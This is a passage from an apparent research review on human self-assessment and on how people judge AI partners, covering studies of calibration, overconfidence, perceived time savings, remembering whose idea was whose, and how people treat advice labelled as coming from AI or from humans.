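Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, ceased to exist when people used AI. Some press reports went further and said that it had reversed. These are the averages from the first study:

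| Actual score | People | Estimated score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 on average (the lowest group) | 110 | 15.3 | +4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | +3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | +2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | +1.7 |

The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves most, so the pattern certainly didn't reverse. At first sight it didn't disappear either. But a table like this can slope even when everyone has the same insight, because of regression to the mean, so the researchers based their conclusion on a statistical model. If θ is a person's skill, then

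chance of a right answer = Φ(θ)

chance as the person sees it = Φ((θ + b)/σ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from earlier sections. The number b is a bias that everyone shares. The number σ measures how weakly people's estimates follow their skill. At σ = 1 everyone simply adds the same amount of confidence. Above 1, estimates bunch together, so low scorers overestimate themselves by more than the shared bias would explain. Fernandes and colleagues count it as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

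For Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, σ was 1.78. For the AI users in the first study it was 1.01. In the second study it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped (1.18 to 1.96 and 0.93 to 1.36). Putting the first study's values of b and σ into the formula gives these estimates:

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
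| 8 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves. With AI, everyone overestimates themselves, though strong performers do so less, mainly because estimates can't exceed 20. Saying that the original pattern "disappeared" therefore means that overestimation declines from weak to strong performers no more steeply than it would if everyone had the same bias.

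A narrower spread of scores could make the pattern look weaker even if people's insight into their own performance hasn't changed. When most people take the AI's answers, most of them score close to the AI, so the best and worst performers have less room to differ in their errors in judging themselves. In the second study, the standard deviation of scores was 3.59 without AI and 2.44 with it.

The paper's published averages and spreads allow a rough test. They imply that each extra right answer went with a rise of about 0.28 points in people's estimates without AI, and about 0.44 points with it. Now compare someone one standard deviation below the average score with someone one standard deviation above it:

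| | Difference in score | Difference in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| With AI's narrower spread, but estimates following scores as weakly as before | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| With AI, as observed | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The narrower spread accounts for about two-thirds of the flattening (1.6 of 2.4 points). It can't easily explain the rest, because when people differ less in skill, luck makes up more of the difference between their scores, so their estimates should track their scores less closely.

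But the rest may not be insight. Among the 136 people in the first study who scored 14, 15 or 16, estimates rose by only 0.3 points as scores rose by two. Nearly all the connection between scores and estimates comes from the lowest group, who gave lower estimates than everyone else. Perhaps some of them knew that they had used the AI badly or hadn't tried hard. Fernandes and colleagues warn that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did. This seems the better reading, since AI didn't make people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

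### People who say they know a lot about AI

In both studies, participants who used AI filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who rated their technical understanding higher didn't score any better, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second.

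The effect is small. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 of a question more than average, while the typical overestimate was nearly four questions. Critical appraisal was more weakly linked to overestimation, significantly so only in the second study, and practical use had no significant link in either study.

The larger problem is that participants rated their own literacy. A person who tends to rate herself highly will say she understands AI and will also say she scored well, even if real knowledge of AI has no effect on her judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that teachers' self-ratings of AI literacy correlated only weakly with their test results. The finding by Fernandes and colleagues is therefore good evidence that people who think they understand AI aren't better judges of what they achieve with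 it, but weak evidence that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues list the self-ratings among their study's limitations.

### What an accurate view of oneself is worth

Suppose a clerk is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure. An AI gives a different answer with 80% confidence, and it is right 80% of the time when it is that confident. Her confidence implies odds of 9 to 1 for her answer, and the AI's implies odds of 4 to 1 against it, so she keeps her answer. Her accuracy justifies odds of only 1.5 to 1, so she should have switched.

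Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much such mistakes matter. They showed 732 people photographs of 160 faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw the probability given by an AI, an image classifier published in 2018. The other 239 never saw it. The researchers told the 493 that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated. They didn't tell any of the participants which answers were right.

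Because everyone judged some faces alone, the researchers could measure each person's ability separately from their self-knowledge:

ability = share of answers on the correct side of 50%

calibration = −|average confidence − share of correct answers|

Calibration here means the size of a person's average bias about their own answers, with a minus sign so that higher is better. About 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

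The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points from 65.5%. It helped less able people more: for each standard deviation of extra ability, the gain fell by 2.2 points. At a given ability, each standard deviation of better calibration raised the gain by 1.4 points. The fitted numbers give these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average:

| | Poor calibration | Good calibration |
|---|---|---|
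| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained most. As expected from the clerk's example, overconfident people lost out mainly on faces where the AI was right, and underconfident people on faces where it was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing*, as Koch summarises it, similarly found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little.

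Calibration made no measurable difference to people who worked without the AI, which makes it less likely that calibration was just a proxy for ability. The result also held when the researchers controlled for a short intelligence test and for errors in measuring ability. But they didn't assign people to be well or badly calibrated, so some other trait, such as care or patience, could still explain the result.

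They then used their model to simulate a world without miscalibration. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between someone a quarter of the way up the ranking and someone three-quarters of the way up:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's real calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

The AI alone reduces the gap by 34%, and the AI combined with perfectly calibrated users reduces it by 61%. Calibration makes this difference in the simulation because the least able people were also among the worst calibrated, so they lose most of the AI's potential benefit. The simulation assumes that people who became well calibrated would use the AI as well as those who already were, but no one in the experiment went from poorly to well calibrated.

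### How much time did it save?

People can also misjudge how long their work took. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 developers did real tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by about 20%. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with more developers. It reported in February 2026 that tasks now seemed to take less time with AI, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers had refused to do some of their tasks without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured speed-up is too small. A developer who believes today that AI saves her a fifth of her time may well be right. But the developers in the first trial believed the same about work on which AI had slowed them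 down, so their belief can't have come from an accurate sense of how long the work took.

People have a similar illusion about much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with GPT-4o available. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
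|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long they would need alone, but they overestimated how much time the AI would save. They expected it to save 56 seconds, and it saved about 8, which was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the AI than alone. Across all the tasks, writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, which people may have left out of their predictions. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save them only about 11 seconds.

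People also used the AI more often than a separate group said they would prefer to. On easy tasks, 20% of answers in the first group favoured using AI, while the second group used it 38% of the time. On harder tasks the figures were 46% and 57%. The study can't quite show that people misjudge how much they use AI, because the two figures came from different people. The first group also gave their preferences, which isn't the same as predicting what they would do. The second group had a chatbot directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as use, even if someone sent it out of curiosity.

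A little experience with AI didn't improve people's judgment. In another experiment with 592 people, those who had to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also slightly less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this only minutes later, so the effect may be only a momentary habit.

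### Remembering whose idea it was

People's opinion of their own ability depends partly on what they remember having done. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the sea, and then to write a sentence about each solution. People worked with GPT-4.1 mini on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they had its help with both, only one or neither. About a week later they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped write the sentence.

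| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When participants had written a sentence based on the AI's idea, they usually took credit for the idea. Their accuracy was below chance, yet their average confidence was 80 out of 100, nearly the same as in the other cases.

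The design explains some of this, because people saw only the sentence and had to work out where the idea came from. A sentence in their own style suggested that the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. When they didn't remember, they guessed that an idea was their own 57% of the time. At the end, people overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

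In ordinary work, people might find it harder to remember what the AI contributed. In the experiment, people using AI for a sentence had to paste its text and could only delete words from it, so each sentence was clearly either the AI's or their own. A clerk might rewrite half of an AI-drafted reply and later remember all of it as hers. If she then judges her skill by her best replies, she will credit herself with some of the AI's ideas.

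### Catching the AI's confidence

Working with an AI can also change how sure people feel about answers they give without it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used facts such as age and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, then 40 in which they saw an AI's answer and confidence after giving their own, then 40 alone again. The AI, a random forest, was right on 80% of the questions, and its average confidence was also 80%.

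The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's. The distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while people worked with the AI, and it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller after they stopped working with it. People were right about 64% of the time throughout, so anyone whose confidence rose from 70% towards 80% was becoming more overconfident. Someone who started at 95% would have become better calibrated by moving towards 80%.

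Feedback weakened the effect. While people worked with the AI, the distance shrank by 0.32 standard deviations among those who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by 0.53 among those who didn't. After the AI was removed, the remaining change was 0.18 standard deviations with feedback, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.41 without feedback.

Everyone worked with the same AI, and no group did all 120 questions alone, so practice could explain some of the drift in confidence. The distance between people's confidence and the AI's fell when the AI's confidence appeared on the screen, which suggests that the AI caused at least part of the drift. A stronger test would give some people an AI that is 60% confident and others one that is 95% confident, and see whether the two groups' confidence diverges. The blood-cell experiment, in which novices picked up an AI's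 caution, came closer to this.

### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Calibration training usually means making many judgements, stating one's confidence in each, and then seeing how often they were right. Caplin and colleagues cite studies from 1980 to 2024 in which training improved calibration, in some cases after less than an hour, but they leave open whether it would help people who work with AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested several ways of calibrating people's confidence in themselves, including feedback. According to Koch, better-calibrated people relied on AI more sensibly and got better joint results.

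In the blood-cell experiment, the cautious probabilities cut novices' miscalibration by about a third, while feedback on its own did little. The promise of a bonus for accurate estimates didn't seem to help either, since the AI users in Fernandes and colleagues' second study, who were offered one, were as overconfident as those in the first.

Training may also correct only part of the problem. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested feedback on visual judgements and found that it made people less overconfident overall but no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

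In the second study, AI users' estimates of their scores on the law-school test were typically off by 5.0 points (root-mean-square error). If training had removed their average bias of 3.8 points and changed nothing else, their estimates would still have been off by 3.3. Guessing the group's average score of 13.3 for everyone would have been off by only 2.4.

For the faces, judging by the fitted numbers, training that improved calibration by one standard deviation would raise the benefit of AI from about 7 points to a little over 8, if calibration is the cause. Even without training, 68% of the people who worked with the AI would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer every time.

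## How far findings about human teammates apply to AI

Much of what psychologists know about how people judge a partner's work comes from experiments with human partners. Those findings apply to AI only if people think about human and AI partners in the same way and both give similar clues to how good they are. The most direct check is to give some people a human partner and others an AI that performs equally well.

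### One quiz, two kinds of partner

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues ran such an experiment in January 2023 for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They gave 203 online workers in the United States 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every set, participants estimated how many questions they and their partner had each got right. Half had a partner described as an AI system, and the other half had a human partner with a name such as Anna or Felix. Accurate estimates of the partner's score earned a bonus of up to $2.

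The human partners were the five best and five worst performers among 34 people in a pilot study. The researchers chose the AI partners from several variants of two early language-model systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, by finding those whose scores in each subject were closest to the human partners' scores.

A third of the participants never learned anyone's score. On average, they estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did, out of 12, and that the other person scored only 0.8 points higher. They knew only whether the partner was an AI or a person, so the label alone made a difference of about 2.2 points.

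In early 2023, it was reasonable to expect a computer to know more capital cities than a stranger, and participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen models that scored about as well as people. A current model would probably get nearly all of these questions right, so the same expectation might now be too low. The AI users in Fernandes and colleagues' first study also overestimated GPT-4o, a later model, but that study had no group with a human partner, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between the AI and human labels has changed.

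The other participants learned both scores after each set. Their estimates of the partner's score changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still estimated an accurate AI's score to be about 0.6 points (five percentage points) higher than that of an equally accurate person. For weak partners, the gap was about 0.2 points.

With both kinds of partner, people failed to recognize how much worse the weak partners were. The weak partners scored about three points below the average participant, yet after 16 sets of feedback, people still thought that they and their weak partner had done about equally well. Feedback hardly corrected their estimates of their own scores. The experiment compared partner labels, and Kelly and colleagues didn't set out to test whether better trivia players judged their partners more accurately.

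### One intelligence or several abilities

To find out what people believed about their partners, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its basic formula is

score = f(ability − difficulty)

where f turns the difference into a whole number from 0 to 12, with some random noise. The researchers fitted this formula to people's actual scores, to their estimates of their own scores, and to their estimates of the partner's scores. The last of these gives the ability people thought the partner had, and how hard they thought each set was for it.

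They then compared a version in which the partner has a single ability with one in which it has a separate ability for each of the four subjects. The researchers tested how well each version predicted the estimates people made for their last four sets, which had been held back. For AI partners, the single-ability version typically gave the estimate a person actually made a probability of about 16%, and the four-ability version about 18%, compared with 8% for a random guess. The result for human partners was similar. So people do notice that a partner is better at some subjects than at others.

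But they expected an AI's abilities to go together much more than a person's. The strength of this expectation determines how far a judge generalises from one subject to another. If partners vary equally in two subjects, and ability in one has a correlation of r with ability in the other, then on average

expected lead in the second subject = r × lead in the first subject

If a partner scores 20 points above average on cities, the best guess is that it scores 4 points above average on art history when the correlation between the two subjects is 0.2, and 16 points above when it is 0.8. The true correlations in the experiment were similar for people and AI, but participants acted as though the AI's were higher. After a first round with a weak AI partner, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too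 low.

The researchers matched the AI partners to people subject by subject, so the AI partners had human strengths and weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows what the label "AI" leads people to expect, but not how uneven real AI systems are. The same expectation would be more harmful with an AI that had a stranger mix of abilities.

### Starting from oneself

Kelly and colleagues also tested three accounts of how people use their own performance when they judge a partner. In the first, people assume that the partner has their own abilities and finds the same questions hard. In the second, they keep their own sense of difficulty but move the partner's ability up or down in each subject. In the third, their view of the partner has nothing to do with their view of themselves. The researchers used each account to predict people's estimates in the next round. Converted from the published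 fit statistics, these are the typical probabilities each account gave to the estimates people actually made:

| Account | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is just like me | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Same difficulties as me, different ability | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Unrelated to me | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Random guess | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The first account, pure projection, did worse than random guessing for both human and AI partners. The second was clearly the best for human partners. The third was slightly ahead for AI partners, but a difference between 11.3% and 11.9% is weak evidence that people judge an AI without reference to themselves.

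The participants who got no feedback showed the same contrast. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimates for an AI hardly changed. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected questions that are hard for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, but by about half as much as for a person. People therefore seem to project onto AI, but less than onto other people. In the trivia experiment, the 12-point scale may explain some of this difference, because someone who expects an AI to get 11 or 12 questions right has little room to raise or lower that estimate from set to set.

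An older experiment suggests that people also judge the skill of humans and algorithms differently. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, had participants watch people and algorithms make predictions and work out how good each one was. When a prediction matched what the participant would probably have said, participants gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and blamed people less for being wrong. Perhaps people see a mistake they would have made themselves as bad luck when a person makes it, but as poor ability when an algorithm does.

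This pushes estimates in favour of human partners, whereas the trivia players favoured the AI to the end. The two results are compatible because the trivia players saw only their partner's total for each set, so they couldn't tell whether its mistakes were understandable, and most of the AI's advantage in their estimates came from expectations they held before seeing any scores. The algorithms of 2013 were also very different from a chatbot that explains its answers in sentences.

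### The same advice under two labels

In both experiments, people judged how good their partner was. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people use advice differently when it is labelled as coming from AI rather than from people. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographed and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction, which some participants believed came from AI and others believed came from people. The researchers had made up all the predictions without using an AI system, and half were wrong.

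Labelling the guidance as coming from AI or from people made no significant difference. People were right on 66% of the faces with the AI label and 67% with the human label. They agreed with the guidance on an average of 48.4 out of 80 faces with the AI label and 46.9 with the human label.

Participants agreed with the guidance much more often when it was right, and the paper concludes that they used it strategically. But people who ignored the guidance would have shown the same pattern. In an earlier study without guidance, people judged the faces correctly about 67% of the time. Someone that accurate who never looked at the predictions would agree with about 27 of the 40 right ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones.

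| | Agreed with right guidance (of 40) | Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from someone who ignores it | 26.8 | 13.2 |
| Guidance labelled human | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Guidance labelled AI | 30.5 | 17.9 |

People shifted their answers towards the guidance by three to five faces, whichever label it carried, and by at least as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They failed to separate good advice from bad, which explains why they were no more accurate than people without guidance.

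Pearson and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence separated their own right answers from their wrong ones. This measure, meta-d′, was 0.09 with human guidance (range of uncertainty 0.04 to 0.18) and 0.13 with AI guidance (0.03 to 0.18). The ranges overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that the label changed people's insight into their own answers. The researchers didn't ask participants to judge the adviser, so these figures don't show how well they could do that.

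People with a more favourable view of AI did worse at the task when the guidance was labelled as AI, but the researchers didn't find this link in the group with human guidance. They suggest that AI may affect decisions in a way that human advice doesn't. However, finding a significant link in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment is consistent with this. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but wrong advice did about as much harm whether or not it had that label. So a label can change how people rate advice without changing how much the advice influences them.

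Labelling a teammate as AI may matter more for how people experience the team. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, describe interviews by Musick and colleagues with people who had worked in all-human teams or in teams whose "AI" members were really people. The second group said that communication was difficult and that the team struggled to reach a shared understanding. These complaints must have come largely from their belief that they were working with AI.

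The same review reports that teams generally trust a new human member more than an AI. This and the trivia players' high opinion of their AI partners can both be true, because trusting a teammate is different from estimating its score, and trust depends on the task. People trust AI more with technical work than with social work, and in one chess study they trusted an AI's suggestions more than a person's.

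### Teammates nobody recognised as AI

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite experiment, which hid the label and varied the behaviour. In August and September 2025, 905 people held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. The groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car, or thought up a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were chatbots running on a large language model, with neutral names like everyone else's. Nobody had told the participants that this was possible.

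Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether each teammate had been a person or an AI. Participants called the AI teammates "AI" 30.8% of the time and the human teammates "AI" 27.6% of the time. In signal-detection terms, this is a d′ of about 0.09, or almost no ability to tell them apart. The conditions favoured the chatbots, which had instructions to write casually and make occasional small mistakes. The participants also had no reason to look for an AI until the discussion was over, so people who had been warned might do better.

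Some chatbots were supportive and others contrarian, and this behaviour still had clear effects. In groups with two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered people's sense that it was safe to speak up by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with all-human groups. Independent raters who didn't know which groups included an AI scored these groups' discussions about 0.9 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised the score by about 0.6 standard deviations. These effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each participant had recognised the AI.

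People react to how a teammate behaves even when they don't know it is an AI, so findings about how people react to difficult and encouraging colleagues probably apply to AI teammates too. But Yan and colleagues measured the mood and quality of the discussion, and didn't ask anyone to estimate how good a teammate's ideas were. Mood would have been a poor guide to how much people benefited. In the survival task, people who had argued with a contrarian AI improved their own rankings by about 0.9 standard deviations more than members of all-human groups did.

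### Skill at working with an AI

Some people might work well with an AI for the same reason they work well with other people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with a chatbot running either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the Llama model by 23.

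They also used item response theory to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. This model predicted the results better than one with a single ability per person. People who did well alone still performed best overall with AI, but those who did worse alone gained more from it.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what others know and think performed better with AI, but not when working alone. They also found that the AI gave better answers at times when a person was doing more of this perspective-taking.

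That last finding suggests an explanation that has little to do with judging the AI's accuracy. Someone who realises what the AI hasn't been told will write a fuller question and get a better answer, but may be no better than anyone else at recognising when the answer is wrong. The study measured the quality of the joint results and didn't ask people how accurate they thought the AI was.

A later account by one of the researchers makes it less likely that people were simply copying the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that people also did better with the AI on problems it couldn't solve alone. They must have contributed something there, perhaps by rejecting a bad answer or by using a half-right one to work out the solution themselves, though the data don't show which.

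The same paper says that people with no perspective-taking ability get no benefit from AI. The estimate behind this is close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from −0.84 to 0.70. The estimated benefit on problems the AI couldn't solve was 0.80, apparently on the same kind of scale, so the evidence is compatible with either harm or a fairly large benefit for people with no perspective-taking ability.

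Researchers could test whether perspective-taking helps people judge an AI by showing everyone the same AI answers and measuring how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Using the same answers would prevent anyone from getting better ones by asking better questions.

### Liking a partner that scores less

People may also choose a partner for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a computer game in which they and an AI agent caught moving targets for a shared score. The five agents followed fixed rules and weren't language models. One chose targets without regard to the player. The other four were variants designed to be more considerate, including one that avoided any target the player was already chasing and another that mostly left the valuable targets to the player.

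The agent that ignored the player scored the most points itself, and when targets were scarce, its teams also scored slightly more than the others. Yet players preferred it in only 20% of comparisons with another agent when targets were scarce, and in 23% when there were many. They preferred the agent that avoided the player's targets in 65% of its comparisons when targets were scarce and 62% when there were many. Its teams scored nearly as much as the ignoring agent's teams when targets were scarce, and slightly more when there were many.

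The gap between the player's score and the agent's score predicted which agent people preferred, but neither score did on its own. People liked agents that left them with a similar share of the points, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

The players could see the scores on the screen and noticed how good the agents were. When targets were scarce, they rated the inconsiderate agent as competent as two of the considerate ones, but they didn't want to play with it. A survey that asks people which AI they prefer is therefore a poor measure of which one they think performs best. The study had no human partners, so it can't show whether people would forgive a human teammate for taking all the points.

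### How an AI differs from a colleague

Experiments that change only whether a teammate is labeled human or AI can't detect problems that come from how AI systems work. Several differences between AI systems and people could lead someone to misjudge an AI, even using methods that work well for judging people.

An AI that can answer hard questions may still fail easy ones. Riedl and Rosas give a widely shared example in which someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance is short enough to walk, and the model overlooks that the car has to get there too. They conjecture that models fail when an answer depends on combining facts that support different answers, even if people find the question easy. If they are right, people judging an AI could learn to consider how many facts must be combined to answer a question, rather than how hard it feels. This conjecture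 still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

A second difference is in the outward signs of knowledge. In Bower and colleagues' experiment, the number of details people gave was a good sign of how much they knew, probably because people can't usually supply details they don't know. But a language model can write a detailed answer on almost anything. Pearson and colleagues note that people pause, stumble and rephrase when they are unsure, and that AI output often lacks these signs, so readers may overestimate its certainty. Human colleagues also offer warnings, such as "check the second paragraph". In simulated drone missions that Schmutz and colleagues review, teams with an AI member volunteered less information than all-human teams and asked each other for less. Those agents predate current chatbots, which people can at least ask how certain an answer is.

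The third difference, that an AI makes unfamiliar mistakes, could improve people's judgements of individual items but worsen their judgements of the AI overall. A judge who knows the subject is more likely to catch a mistake that she wouldn't make herself. But she can't tell from her own experience where the AI will make such mistakes, which makes its overall performance harder to assess.

Updates to an AI system limit how much evidence people can collect about each version. Suppose a clerk checks five answers a week against the official guidance. After three years with a colleague who is right 80% of the time, she has checked 780 answers and can estimate his accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. If the office changes its AI model every three months, she has checked only 65 answers from each version, and her estimate could be off by 10 points. When updates are frequent, how well people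 judge an AI may depend mostly on how quickly they learn and which old lessons they keep. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that human learning deserves more attention from researchers.

Finally, a colleague has a reputation to lose. Suppose he gains G if he says he is certain and turns out to be right, and loses L if he turns out to be wrong. If p is his chance of being right, it pays to claim certainty only when

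p > L / (G + L)

If a teammate who says "I'm certain" loses four times as much when he is found to be wrong as he gains when he is right, he should say it only when he is more than 80% sure. His colleagues can then learn something from the claim. If he loses nothing by being wrong, he may as well always say it.

Unlike a human colleague, a chatbot doesn't lose standing at work when it is confidently wrong. But its developer might lose customers, and can train the model to avoid unjustified certainty, which would have the same effect as concern for reputation. People also overstate their confidence, especially when nobody will check. So the difference between people and chatbots is one of degree, and the argument for it is based on incentives, not an experiment. Researchers could test the argument by letting some human advisers keep their track record between rounds and giving others a new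 name each round.

### Which findings carry over

People tend to trust human teammates more as they work together. According to Schmutz and colleagues, trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time because people expect too much at the start. The trivia players' estimates fit this pattern, since they favoured the AI by a wide margin at first and a smaller one later. If a future AI exceeds people's expectations, their trust in it might rise with experience, as it tends to with human teammates.

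The table sorts the main findings about human partners by how well they apply to AI. "Untested" means there seems to be no direct comparison yet.

| Finding about human partners | Does it apply to AI? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a partner partly by their own performance | Yes, but more weakly | Trivia quiz with models of early 2023; maths questions with ChatGPT 3.5 |
| People learn from a partner's record but stop short of the truth | Yes | Trivia quiz |
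| Advice sways people whether it is right or wrong | Yes, under either label | Face experiment with invented guidance |
| A teammate's manner affects the whole group | Yes, even when nobody recognises the AI | Group discussions in 2025 |
| Trust grows as teammates work together | No, it tends to fall from a high start | Review of studies up to 2024 |
| More detail usually means more knowledge | No | Longer explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini raised confidence without helping people find mistakes |
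| Someone who can answer hard questions can answer easy ones | Not for ChatGPT 3.5; untested for current models | Maths questions in 2023 |
| Skilled judges grade individual answers better | Probably, but untested side by side | Kruger and Dunning's graders marked only other students; most studies of AI didn't measure task skill |
| Weak judges underrate excellent work | Untested | A high opinion of AI in general could offset it |
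| People give unequal partners equal weight | Untested | People often give AI advice too little weight, which may have other causes |
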